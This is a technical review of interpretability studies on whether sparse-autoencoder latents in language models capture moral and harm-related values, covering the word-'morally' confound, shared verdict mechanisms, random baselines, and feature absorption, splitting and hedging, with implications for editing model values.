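The labels may not be very stable. At two layers, the lists for both versions of Llama-3.1-8B include a latent with the same number but a different label. Latent 44965 at layer 23 responds to atrocities according to one list and to children's vulnerability according to the other. The matching numbers are unlikely to be a coincidence, because each dictionary has about 131,000 latents. Either one of the lists contains an error, or the same dictionary was used for both models and these latents were labeled twice.

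Selecting latents by their cosine with a moral vector also makes a match look more meaningful than it is, because every vector has ten nearest latents, whether or not the dictionary contains any moral features. Among 131,072 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the ten closest to a given vector would have cosines of about 0.06 with it. In the Llama models, the selected latents matched the moral vectors much better than the study's random baseline at every layer tested. But latents from a dictionary trained on language should match almost any contrast between two kinds of text better than random directions do. The ten best latents for a non-moral contrast, such as cooking versus sport, would be a more informative baseline.

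The vectors are not a very precise measure either. The researchers tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the median base model, a post about authority scored higher along the authority vector than a comparison post about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For loyalty, the figure was 56 percent. In all 14 models, the activations barely distinguished posts about loyalty from posts about authority.

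### Steering with ten latents at once

The researchers next added up the ten decoder directions for each foundation, scaled the sum to length 1 and steered the models with it. In 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation, this combined direction had a stronger effect on moral questionnaire scores than the moral vector did.

They conclude that the latents are causal handles on moral behaviour. This is true of the ten together, but says little about any one of them, because a sum of vectors that all lean the same way leans that way more than each of its members. If ten otherwise perpendicular directions each have a cosine of 0.2 with the moral vector, their sum has a cosine of 0.54 with it. Even the ten best random directions would reach about 0.2. The results for loyalty illustrate the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering along the ten loyalty latents raised the loyalty score, although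 none of the listed latents has a loyalty label. (The researchers suggest that their sample of 50,000 web documents was too small to reveal what these latents represent.)

Steering with the combined latents could also reduce knowledge more than steering with the moral vector. When the added vector was a fifth as long as a typical activation vector, steering in either direction with the latents lowered the MMLU score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by about 3.4 points, while the moral vector lowered it by 0.6 points or less. The comparison is rough because the unsteered score was 65.2 in one test and 62.9 in the other. In the other three models, the latents lowered the score by at most about 1.3 points.

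The researchers tested the moral vector in 11 models. No model's score fell by more than 2.25 points at that strength, but one fell by 5.2 points at twice the strength. These figures probably understate a little how much steering can harm factual knowledge. One of the models scored 26 percent on the four-option questions before any steering, barely above chance, so its score had little room to fall. The researchers also steered only at the last token of the prompt, which left the facts recorded at earlier tokens untouched.

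### Moral content or the word "morally"?

A latent that affects how a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" might respond to moral content, to judgments of conduct by any standard, or just to the word "morally". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these possibilities.

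Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases in which one version is better than the other. In a moral pair, for example, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. Other pairs differ by a non-moral norm: prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip), etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host of a party), aesthetics (trimming or hacking the hedges of a mansion) or evidence (verifying or trusting a surprising statistic). In descriptive pairs, something is in a better or worse state but nobody's conduct is at issue. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which the raters largely agreed with the design: 80 moral pairs, 107 with other norms and 40 descriptive ones. The raters also scored how far they considered the difference a moral one, on a scale from 0 to 3. The moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs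 with other norms averaged 0.2.

Liga and colleagues tested 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the pairs, ending each phrase once with "is morally" and once with "is". They scored each phrase by taking the model's probability for 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", and subtracting its probability for 14 negative ones. The gap between the scores for the two phrases in each pair measures how strongly the model favours the better one.

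Seven of the models had SAEs, with 14 dictionaries in all. An earlier search had found between 37 and 222 latents in each dictionary that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones, and many studies would have called these moral latents. On the new pairs, their activation depended mainly on the word "morally". With that word at the end, descriptive phrases activated them between 70 and 99 percent as much as moral phrases did, even though a prompt like "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" hardly makes sense. Without the word, their activation on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33 percent of its level with the word.

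Liga and colleagues showed this most clearly in a smaller experiment on one layer of Llama-3.2-1B. They swapped the last words of the prompts and recorded the average activation of 91 such latents.

| Phrase | Last word | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "morally" | 0.150 |
| Moral | "typically" | 0.007 |
| Neutral | "morally" | 0.096 |
| Neutral | The original neutral ending | 0.001 |

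Related words had weaker effects. "Ethically" produced about four fifths of the activation, "socially" half and "logically" a third. "Morally speaking" at the start of the sentence produced almost none.

The search method explains much of this. The original moral prompts ended in "morally", the neutral ones did not, and the researchers read the latents at the last word of each prompt. Such a search will find word detectors first, even if the dictionary also contains latents for moral content. When the researchers compared moral prompts with prompts about other norms that also ended in "morally", they found smaller sets of latents, and in 11 of the 14 dictionaries these responded clearly more strongly to moral content. Descriptive phrases activated them only 9 to 40 percent as much.

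They then used half of the new pairs to choose latents and the other half to measure the effect of removing those latents. Without the word "morally", removal shrank the moral gap by 5 to 10 percent in four of the ten dictionaries and had little effect on other pairs. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the moral gap fell by 0.054 and the gap for other norms did not change. This is the study's best evidence for latents specific to morality, but these latents hardly form a single unit. Some respond to words such as "stealing" or "torture", a few to abstract ideas such as injustice, and many to function words and punctuation.

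### One mechanism for many verdicts

If the latents mostly detect a word, some other part of the model must produce the verdict. Liga and colleagues looked for that part in the attention heads, the parallel units within each layer's attention step. They ran a model on the worse version of a pair, replaced one head's output with that head's output on the better version, and recorded how much the score changed.

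The moral prompts produced larger effects overall, so nearly every head had a larger effect on them than on the original neutral prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B, the difference was significant for 442 of the 512 heads, and a simple comparison would have wrongly classed most of the model's heads as moral. Liga and colleagues therefore divided each head's effect by the total for all heads on the same pair. They then took the ten heads per model identified using an earlier set of moral pairs, and compared these heads' share of the total effect on the new moral pairs with their share on pairs about other norms.

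The ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5 percent interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). The heads therefore contributed about as much to judgments of a forgotten tent or a hacked hedge as to judgments of cruelty to a child. The models' judgments also depended on these heads. When the prompt ended in "morally", replacing the heads' outputs with their averages removed about 23 percent of the moral gap and 28 percent of the gap for other norms. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark written by other researchers, the same replacement removed 37 to 39 percent of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3 percent.

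The mechanism seems to serve judgements of good and bad in general, not just judgements of conduct. With the word "morally" left out, the heads carried the same share when someone won or lost a raffle as when someone broke a norm. The mechanism may be less important when the answer contains no evaluative word. When the models had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B", in only about half of them did removing the heads do more damage than removing any of the random sets of ten heads.

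Liga and colleagues found a single direction that moved all the verdicts they tested. This fits the idea that the ratings of morality, grammar and price in Cho and colleagues' study share a later computation, although Liga and colleagues did not test grammar or price. They estimated the direction from pairs about non-moral norms and added it three quarters of the way through each model. In all 14 models, it made the scores for moral, non-moral and descriptive phrases more favourable. Directions estimated separately from moral pairs and from other norms had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.94. Using such a direction to make a model more tolerant of theft would probably also make it more tolerant of unchecked statistics.

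### The models still know which judgements are moral

A model can use a shared mechanism for verdicts and still distinguish the standards behind them. Liga and colleagues showed each model five examples, then had it complete the phrase "is a matter of" with words such as "ethics", "safety" or "manners". The models picked the raters' standard in 81 to 92 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing.

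The information is present even when the prompt doesn't require it. In the eight smallest models, Liga and colleagues used a Jacobian lens, which replaces the remaining layers with a linear approximation to estimate which words the current activations favour. At the best layer, the lens separated moral pairs from those about other norms almost perfectly. They also used the lens to derive a direction associated with the moral words. Removing that direction, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, reduced the moral gap by 2 to 8 percent in most of these models and by 9 to 11 percent in Gemma-2B-Instruct. The gap for other norms fell by about half as much or not at all. In seven of the eight models, the drop was specific to moral pairs. The direction came from category words, not the test pairs, so the result cannot be due to choosing a direction that fit those pairs.

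A scenario's moral label is also distinct from its topic. Liga and colleagues wrote 23 sets of twin pairs in which the same harm falls either on other people or on the agent alone. In one example, a driver sets off without fastening either a child's seatbelt or their own. A classifier trained on the main pairs identified the moral twin from the activations 90 percent of the time. But removing the neurons that seemed specific to morality weakened the verdicts on both twins about equally, so those neurons apparently respond to the situation, such as driving without a seatbelt.

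Whether moral judgement is "separate" in these models therefore depends on whether the word refers to how the models represent it or how they produce the verdict. The information that a judgement is moral has its own direction, but removing that direction changes the verdict only slightly. The heads and the direction that produce the verdict have large effects, but they are also used for many other judgements. An edit to the direction that marks a judgement as moral could be precise but have little effect. Editing the components that produce the verdict could change the model's moral verdicts, but only by changing other verdicts as well.

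These results come from short plain-text phrases rather than conversations, and from models of at most 14 billion parameters. They also don't measure factual knowledge. Even the descriptive pairs, such as a good harvest and a bad one, differ in value, so they cannot show whether editing the shared mechanism would make a model forget facts about agriculture.

### What a separate value latent would have to do

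A latent that is a separate unit for ethical evaluation should respond more to moral content than to other norms in sentences of the same form. This should hold for most moral content, whatever the topic or wording. Changing the latent should change the model's moral verdicts on examples not used to select it, without changing its other judgements or its recall of individual facts. The latent should also reappear when the SAE is retrained from a different random initialization.

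| Requirement | How to test it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Compare moral pairs with other norms in the same sentence | Poor for latents selected against neutral prompts, better for those selected against other norms |
| Coverage | Look for moral cases on which the latent stays silent | Poor for latents that depend on the word "morally" |
| Causal effect | Remove the latent on new examples and test facts too | Small groups of latents carry 5 to 10 percent of the moral gap in some dictionaries; effects on individual facts are unknown |
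| Stability | Retrain the SAE from new random starts | Doubtful for SAEs in general |

A latent can be very selective while covering only a small part of a value, which is easy to overlook. One that fires only on cruelty to animals would be selective but of little use for measuring or steering a model's ethical evaluation in general. Feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides a general latent into narrower ones, makes such narrow latents more likely.

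High selectivity on balanced test pairs can also be misleading. Suppose a latent fires on 90 percent of moral judgements and 1 percent of everything else. If moral judgements make up half a percent of ordinary text, only about 31 percent of the latent's activations would be on moral judgements. Editing the latent would then mostly affect other content, possibly including facts.

### SAEs against random baselines

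More broadly, the usual tests may not be able to tell a real feature from an arbitrary direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial activations built from known features. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at a time, and gave four kinds of SAE the correct number of latents and sparsity.

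When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations. One of them matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the TopK SAE recovered 43 percent and the other three recovered between 7 and 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common. If those three had found exactly the most common 8 percent, they would have missed every feature active on less than about 3 percent of inputs, which presumably includes a feature for cruelty.

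They then trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with three partly constrained versions. The first kept the decoder directions fixed at random values, and the second kept the encoder fixed at random values. The third, called soft-frozen, let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at least 0.8.

The soft-frozen version did nearly as well as normal SAEs. In one SAE design, it explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for full training. In another, its latents scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90. (The score is how accurately a language model can use a latent's description to predict which passages activate it.) It also matched or beat normal SAEs on RAVEL, which tests whether an edit can change one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in,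 without changing others, such as the language people speak there. Even with a fixed random decoder, a single latent could predict concepts such as sentiment about as well as one from a normal SAE. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of latents, since among tens of thousands, some will match a concept by chance.

These results make a convincing label or a successful edit weaker evidence that a latent represents a value. They don't show that SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues say explicitly that they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. Several points count in the SAEs' favour.

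The soft-frozen version is much less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to it. Two random directions in the Gemma model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can still move a latent a long way towards a real feature. The versions with truly fixed parts did clearly worse on some tests. They explained only 58 to 60 percent of the variance and scored about 0.6 on RAVEL, where the normal SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74.

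Even with the decoder frozen, the encoder can still learn, so a latent can come to detect a real feature while writing in a random direction. That would explain the good labels and good predictions, and the labels could still be meaningful. It would still be a problem for anyone editing the model, because edits usually steer along the direction the latent writes.

The artificial test may also be harder than the real task in one respect, because its features interfere with each other more. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the interference on a reading is typically about √(20/100), or 0.45 times the strength of the signal. With 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions, it would be about 0.26. However, the artificial features were independent, and correlated features in a real model, such as lethality and harm, could be harder to recover.

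Instability is a related weakness. Korznikov and colleagues cite a report by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. They also observed that decoder directions often stay close to their random starting points during normal training, which would help explain the instability. If two SAEs start from different random directions and both pull a latent towards the same feature, with each latent keeping a cosine of 0.8 with its start, the two latents would end up with a cosine of about 0.36 with each other. Finding different latents after retraining therefore doesn't rule out a common feature. But the direction of a "harm latent" is still partly arbitrary, and an editor who steers along it would also be steering along the arbitrary part.

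### What the dictionary leaves out

Even a stable dictionary describes only part of the activations. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs left up to 35 percent of the variance unexplained, and a value could be represented in that part.

For values, the variance explained on whole prompts is also the wrong measure, because a moral distinction can be a small change to an otherwise identical prompt. Liga and colleagues therefore measured how much of the difference between the two versions of a pair survived in the SAE's reconstruction. If d is the true difference and d̂ is the difference between the two reconstructions, the measure is

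R² = 1 − ‖d − d̂‖² / ‖d‖².

A reconstruction scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it treats the two versions as identical. With "morally" at the end of the prompt, the average score was below zero in 13 of the 14 dictionaries. Without the word, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.49.

An SAE that reconstructs individual prompts well can easily have a negative R² on the difference between two versions of a prompt. For example, suppose the SAE misses 15 percent of the variance of each prompt, the errors are independent, and the squared distance between the versions is 20 percent of the variance. The squared difference between the errors is then 30 percent, which exceeds that 20 percent, so R² is −0.5. The model may therefore still represent the distinction between comforting a child and mocking one well, even when the SAE has no latent that separates them. Liga and colleagues could read the moral label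 from the model's activations even though the SAEs preserved little of the difference within each pair.

The missing part also forces a choice on anyone who edits through an SAE. If the editor replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, any facts in the missing part disappear along with it. Researchers usually avoid this by adding the reconstruction error back, as Liga and colleagues did. Removing latent i then changes the activations to

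x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ.

This preserves the missing part, including any of the value it contains. It is also equivalent to steering against the decoder direction dᵢ with strength fᵢ, so it has the same side effects on facts whose directions overlap with dᵢ. These side effects occur even if the dictionary has separate latents for the value and the fact, because the later layers take x′ as input, not the latents.

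## What do feature splitting and absorption do to a value feature?

An SAE's dictionary often doesn't contain separate latents for a value and a fact, because the SAE can use fewer active latents if it combines features that the language model represents separately.

In feature splitting, a general latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower latents in a larger one, as when "mathematics" splits into "algebra" and "geometry". In feature absorption, the general latent remains but fails to activate in some cases, because a more specific latent supplies its direction in those cases. A latent for US cities might activate for every city except New York and Detroit, which have their own latents. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named and measured absorption.

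In the examples below, the value-relevant feature is harm, in the sense of whether a text involves something that could hurt people.

### Why training rewards absorption

For example, suppose a model represents harm along a unit direction p and nerve agents along a perpendicular unit direction c. Suppose also that every text about nerve agents involves harm, but many harmful texts are about something else. The activations are then p + c for a text about nerve agents and p for any other harmful text.

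The obvious dictionary has one latent that writes p and one that writes c. On a nerve-agent text, both are active at strength 1, so the number of active latents (L0) and the sum of their activations (L1) are both 2.

A cheaper dictionary has a nerve-agent latent that writes along (p + c)/√2, the unit direction halfway between the two. With an activation of √2, this latent rebuilds p + c exactly, so L0 is 1 and L1 is 1.41. The harm latent now has to stay inactive on nerve-agent texts, or it would add p a second time. It can do so by reading p − c instead of p:

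(p − c)·p = 1, (p − c)·(p + c) = 0.

The harm latent still activates at full strength on every other harmful text. Both dictionaries reconstruct all the texts perfectly, so they differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the dictionary with absorption.

Training can move gradually from one dictionary to the other, because Chanin and colleagues prove that each small step towards absorption lowers the loss. In the notation of the example, let the harm latent read p − δc and the nerve-agent latent write c + δp, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the activations on a nerve-agent text add up to 2 − δ, which falls from 2 to 1. Their proof leaves out the length of the decoder directions, which some SAEs include in the penalty. Including it makes the penalty (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls with every step,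 but only from 2 to 1.41.

SAEs that fix the number of active latents have no sparsity penalty, but absorption lets another latent be active, which improves the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in an SAE of this type too.

### Entanglement that exists only in the dictionary

An editor using the sparser dictionary would get the wrong result from either latent. The table shows what remains of the activations, which start as p + c, after each edit.

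| Edit to a nerve-agent text | Result with separate latents | Result with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the "harm" latent | c (the fact remains) | p + c (nothing changes) |
| Remove the "nerve agents" latent | p (the harm remains) | 0 (both disappear) |

Suppressing "harm" therefore misses nerve agents completely, and suppressing "nerve agents" removes the fact and the harm together. The dictionary created this entanglement. In the model, p and c are perpendicular and each has its own dimension, so they aren't in superposition. Someone who measured the cosine between the two decoder directions would get 0.71 and might well wrongly attribute the entanglement to the model.

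SAEs do learn such dictionaries, at least on artificial data. Chanin and colleagues placed four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, which is more than enough space, and trained an SAE with exactly four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, its latent also output the other feature's direction, and the other feature's own latent did not activate when both were present. The SAE still represented the remaining two features perfectly.

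Absorption stops the harm latent from firing on some texts where it should, but the latent's decoder direction is still p. An editor can therefore ignore whether the latent fires and remove p from the model's activations on every text. Removing p from p + c leaves c, which is the clean edit. This doesn't help someone who monitors the latent's activation to detect harm, and it doesn't fix the nerve-agent latent, whose decoder direction is still a mixture.

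Real concepts seldom imply one another so strictly. A crossword clue can mention nerve agents without involving harm. When Chanin and colleagues let the specific feature occur without the general one 5 percent of the time, absorption became partial, and the general latent activated at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. In another experiment, the strength of the general feature varied around 1. Its latent activated at only 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and not at all when the general feature fell to 0.75. A harm latent with this fault would activate only weakly on a typical nerve-agent text and not at all on a slightly milder one.

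### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model using the first letters of words. First letters suit this test because the labels are unambiguous and the hierarchy is strict (the word "short" always starts with S). They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", then a new word whose first letter it had to name. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the new word, then looked for a matching latent in the public Gemma Scope SAEs, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

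Most letters had one or two latents that clearly matched the probe, but no SAE classified words as well as the probes did. Latents in very sparse SAEs gave few false alarms but missed many words, and latents in less sparse SAEs did the reverse.

In one layer-3 dictionary, a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S" did not activate on the word "short", but a latent for the word itself did. The second latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Setting the second latent to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for the letter S, but this had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from what the latent writes. The model was therefore getting the first letter from a latent that people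 would label "short".

To measure how often this happens, they took words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents for the letter. For each word, they estimated how much the model's score for the right letter, relative to the average of the others, would fall without each active latent. They counted the word as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1. The absorption rate is the fraction of all correctly classified words that met these criteria.

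Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including ones trained for the study on small Qwen and Llama models. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries and varied a lot between letters. The measured rate is probably too low, because the measure excludes cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent activates weakly. The measure also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to a later token.

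They also tried an edit similar to one someone might make to a value. They set the latent for a word's first letter to zero and raised the latent for a different letter to its usual level. In layers 7 to 9, this edit often made the model name the new letter when they used the best dictionaries, and narrower dictionaries worked better than wider ones. But these results are averages. The edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others, as one would expect if absorption had left gaps in the latents.

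### From first letters to harm

The standard test for absorption still uses first letters. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes how SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs, changed the measure. SAEBench calculates how much of the probe's direction a latent contributes, rather than estimating what would happen without the latent, and this works at any layer. It still uses the first-letter task, as does *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a newer hierarchical design.

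No one seems to have published measurements of absorption for harm, a moral concept or a preference, so its effect on values is an inference from work on first-letter features and toy models. The inference is plausible because many specific acts, such as poisoning and torture, nearly always imply harm. It also fits Liga and colleagues' finding that some of the latents specific to moral content respond to words like "stealing", although they did not test for absorption. But harm is a matter of degree and has more exceptions than spelling, so partial absorption seems more likely than full absorption.

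If absorption does affect harm, the harm latent would probably stop activating on common topics first. A topic can absorb harm only if it has its own latent, and common topics get their own latents before rare ones do. The harm latent might then fail to activate on text about murder while still activating on text about an obscure poison.

Researchers could test this by using a harmfulness direction, such as Zhao and colleagues', as the probe. They would collect harmful texts that the probe detects but the general harm latents miss. If latent l has activation f and decoder direction d, and h is the probe's direction, the latent's share of the harm signal in activations x is

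f(d·h) / (x·h).

The nerve-agent latent in the invented example has a share of 1, so it supplies all the harm. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a miss. "Short" clearly begins with S, so a latent for words that begin with S has missed a case if it doesn't activate on "short". But a latent that doesn't activate on tax fraud may simply represent physical harm. The probe also must not detect the topics themselves, or a chemistry latent would seem to supply harm merely because the harmful training examples mentioned chemicals.

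A broader test measures whether latents activate on all the texts they should, whatever the cause of a failure. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and had it write ten similar ones. In a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. People judged 79 percent of the new passages that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of genuine activating passages. Average sensitivity, the share of new passages that activate a latent, also fell as dictionaries got wider.

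However, this test could easily miss absorption. If a harm latent never activates on text about nerve agents, the language model won't be shown any passages about them and probably won't write any either. The latent would then score high despite the gap. Tian and colleagues also excluded latents that activate too rarely, so we can learn little from their figures about unusual kinds of harm.

### Larger dictionaries are neither complete nor made of basic parts

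Absorption gets worse in wider dictionaries, but narrow dictionaries leave out information. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined what a larger dictionary adds by "stitching" SAEs together, inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A latent that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that worsens it usually duplicates information already there.

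In an SAE with 1,536 latents trained on GPT-2 Small, 657 latents had no close match in an SAE half that size. One of them responded to "make sure", and the smaller SAE reconstructed text containing that phrase unusually badly. So a smaller SAE can miss a concept completely rather than represent it more coarsely. The larger SAE's other latents mostly represented the same information as the smaller SAE, but with fewer latents active at a time. Some resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, which suggests that they were combinations of those latents.

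Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents to take such combinations apart. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 units. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E, among others. One for rugby included units for sport, Ireland and words beginning with R. We would expect the letter units from absorption, since the word "rugby" always begins with R.

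The units explained 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, whereas the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain roughly 5 percent of a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The decompositions still leave nearly half of each direction unexplained on average. When given the descriptions of a latent's units, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five candidates 73 percent of the time.

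Nobody has reported whether latents for dangerous substances contain a unit for harm. A meta-SAE would be a good way to find out because it requires no list of harmful texts. If it broke the latent for a nerve agent down into chemistry, weapons and harm, someone editing the model would know in advance that suppressing the latent would change more than the model's factual knowledge.

A dictionary can have a latent for a combination of two concepts even when neither concept implies the other. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, but each description needs two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time. Similarly, a large enough dictionary could have a latent for "harmful chemistry" even if most chemistry texts are harmless.

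### How many latents would an editor have to find?

If a general harm latent splits completely into one latent per harmful topic, the number of latents an editor has to find depends on how evenly harmful texts are spread over topics. For example, there could be 1,000 topics, with each text covering one topic. The second most common topic could be half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on.

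| Share of harmful texts to cover | Narrow latents needed |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 24 |
| 90 percent | about 470 |
| 99 percent | about 930 |

An editor could make good progress with the first two dozen latents and then need hundreds more to cover the rest. Tests on common kinds of harm would make the edit look nearly finished long before it was. Some rare topics would probably have no latent at all, so searching the dictionary longer wouldn't help.

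Each narrow latent also encodes facts about its topic. If the latent for topic i writes (p + tᵢ)/√2, where p is the harm direction and tᵢ is a topic direction perpendicular to it, the latent contains equal amounts of harm and topic. Removing it from a text about arson therefore removes information about fire as well as harm. Finding all 1,000 latents would let the edit remove harm from more topics, but it would still remove just as much topic information along with the harm.

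Averaging the latents' decoder directions works better, because it keeps the harm component they share and shrinks the topic components that differ. The average of n such directions has a cosine of √(n/(n + 1)) with harm. For ten latents this is 0.95, and the cosine with each topic is only 0.10. But the calculation assumes that the topics are unrelated. If all ten latents concern weapons, the average will still contain whatever weapons have in common.

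Splitting isn't always a problem. Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for lowercase and capital L, and using them together recovered the general feature well. Two latents for physical and financial harm might give an editor more control than one. However, as Shi and colleagues note, an SAE can score well on standard measures while dividing one feature among several latents, so those scores don't reveal whether a value has split. Averages across a whole dictionary can also mislead. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents accounting for the most activation were less interpretable than the rest and more often had near duplicates. If a value latent has a duplicate, an editor who suppresses only one of the pair leaves part of the value in place.

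### When the dictionary is too small

Using a smaller dictionary to avoid splitting and absorption causes a different fault. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features. If it has a latent for harm but none for nerve agents, it can reduce its reconstruction error by adding a little of the nerve-agent direction to the harm latent. The latent then reconstructs nerve-agent texts better and other harmful texts slightly worse.

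The size of the mixture follows from the frequencies. Suppose the SAE has a single latent, which reads and writes the same direction, and there is no bias. Let q₁ be the share of texts with harm alone and q₂ the share with both harm and nerve agents. The error is smallest when the latent's direction lies at an angle θ from p, towards c, where

tan 2θ = 2q₂/q₁.

With q₁ at 20 percent and q₂ at 5 percent, θ is about 13 degrees, so the latent has a cosine of 0.97 with harm and 0.23 with nerve agents. When Chanin and colleagues trained a single-latent SAE on two artificial features with these frequencies, the second cosine was also about a quarter of the first. The two features were perpendicular in a space of 50 dimensions, so superposition again played no part.

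Removing this latent would leave only 72 percent of the fact in a nerve-agent text, and a false reading of −0.22 for nerve agents in any other harmful text. Unlike absorption, hedging affects the direction the latent writes, so using only that direction and ignoring the activation doesn't avoid the problem.

Hedging also doesn't require a hierarchy. When two features tended to occur together, a low sparsity penalty led to hedging and a high one prevented it. When they tended to occur apart, the latent for one included a negative amount of the other, and a higher penalty didn't help. If gardening seldom appears in harmful texts, a hedged harm latent could contain a little "not gardening", so suppressing harm would make the activations look slightly more like gardening. An SAE with enough latents for both features avoided hedging in these two cases, but with a strict hierarchy it would show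 absorption instead.

Chanin and colleagues estimated hedging in SAEs for real language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones represent, they should lose those parts. So the researchers measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, they tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained even in the largest.

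The baseline of random directions may be too easy to beat. Further training probably moves the old latents mainly along directions in which activations vary a lot, and the new latents lie along such directions too, so some of the measured movement could be ordinary drift. Drift matters most for the small measurements in wide dictionaries and is less likely to explain the large difference between narrow and wide dictionaries.

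Absorption and hedging call for opposite remedies.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| What drives it | Pressure to use few latents | Pressure to reduce reconstruction error |
| Which features it affects | General features and specific ones that imply them | Any correlated features |
| When it gets worse | In wider dictionaries | In narrower dictionaries |
| Effect on a harm latent | It fails to activate on some topics | It reads and writes some of the topics |
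| Likely result of an edit | Harm survives in those topics | Related facts change whenever the latent is active |

No sparse autoencoder width avoids both problems. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths for each task. For a value edit, that would mean testing each width for missed harm and for damaged facts.

### Dictionaries that keep general latents

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, try to keep general and specific latents in one dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, order the latents and require several nested groups to reconstruct the activations on their own. The loss includes the sum

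Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and m takes several values, up to the size of the whole dictionary.

In the invented example, suppose the harm latent belongs to the smallest group and the nerve-agent latent doesn't. If the harm latent doesn't activate on a nerve-agent text, the smallest group reconstructs nothing and its squared error is ‖p + c‖² = 2. If the harm latent activates, the error is ‖c‖² = 1. Training therefore favors activating the harm latent on nerve-agent texts, and the nerve-agent latent only has to add c.

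On artificial data with a hierarchy of features, an ordinary SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka version recovered the true directions almost exactly. Bussmann and colleagues also compared SAEs on a small model trained on children's stories. A 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words and names, but in an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer activated on "Lily", which now had its own latent. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much lower absorption than other designs and were better at removing a chosen concept, the result most relevant to editing values. However, their reconstruction was slightly worse and they took somewhat longer to train.

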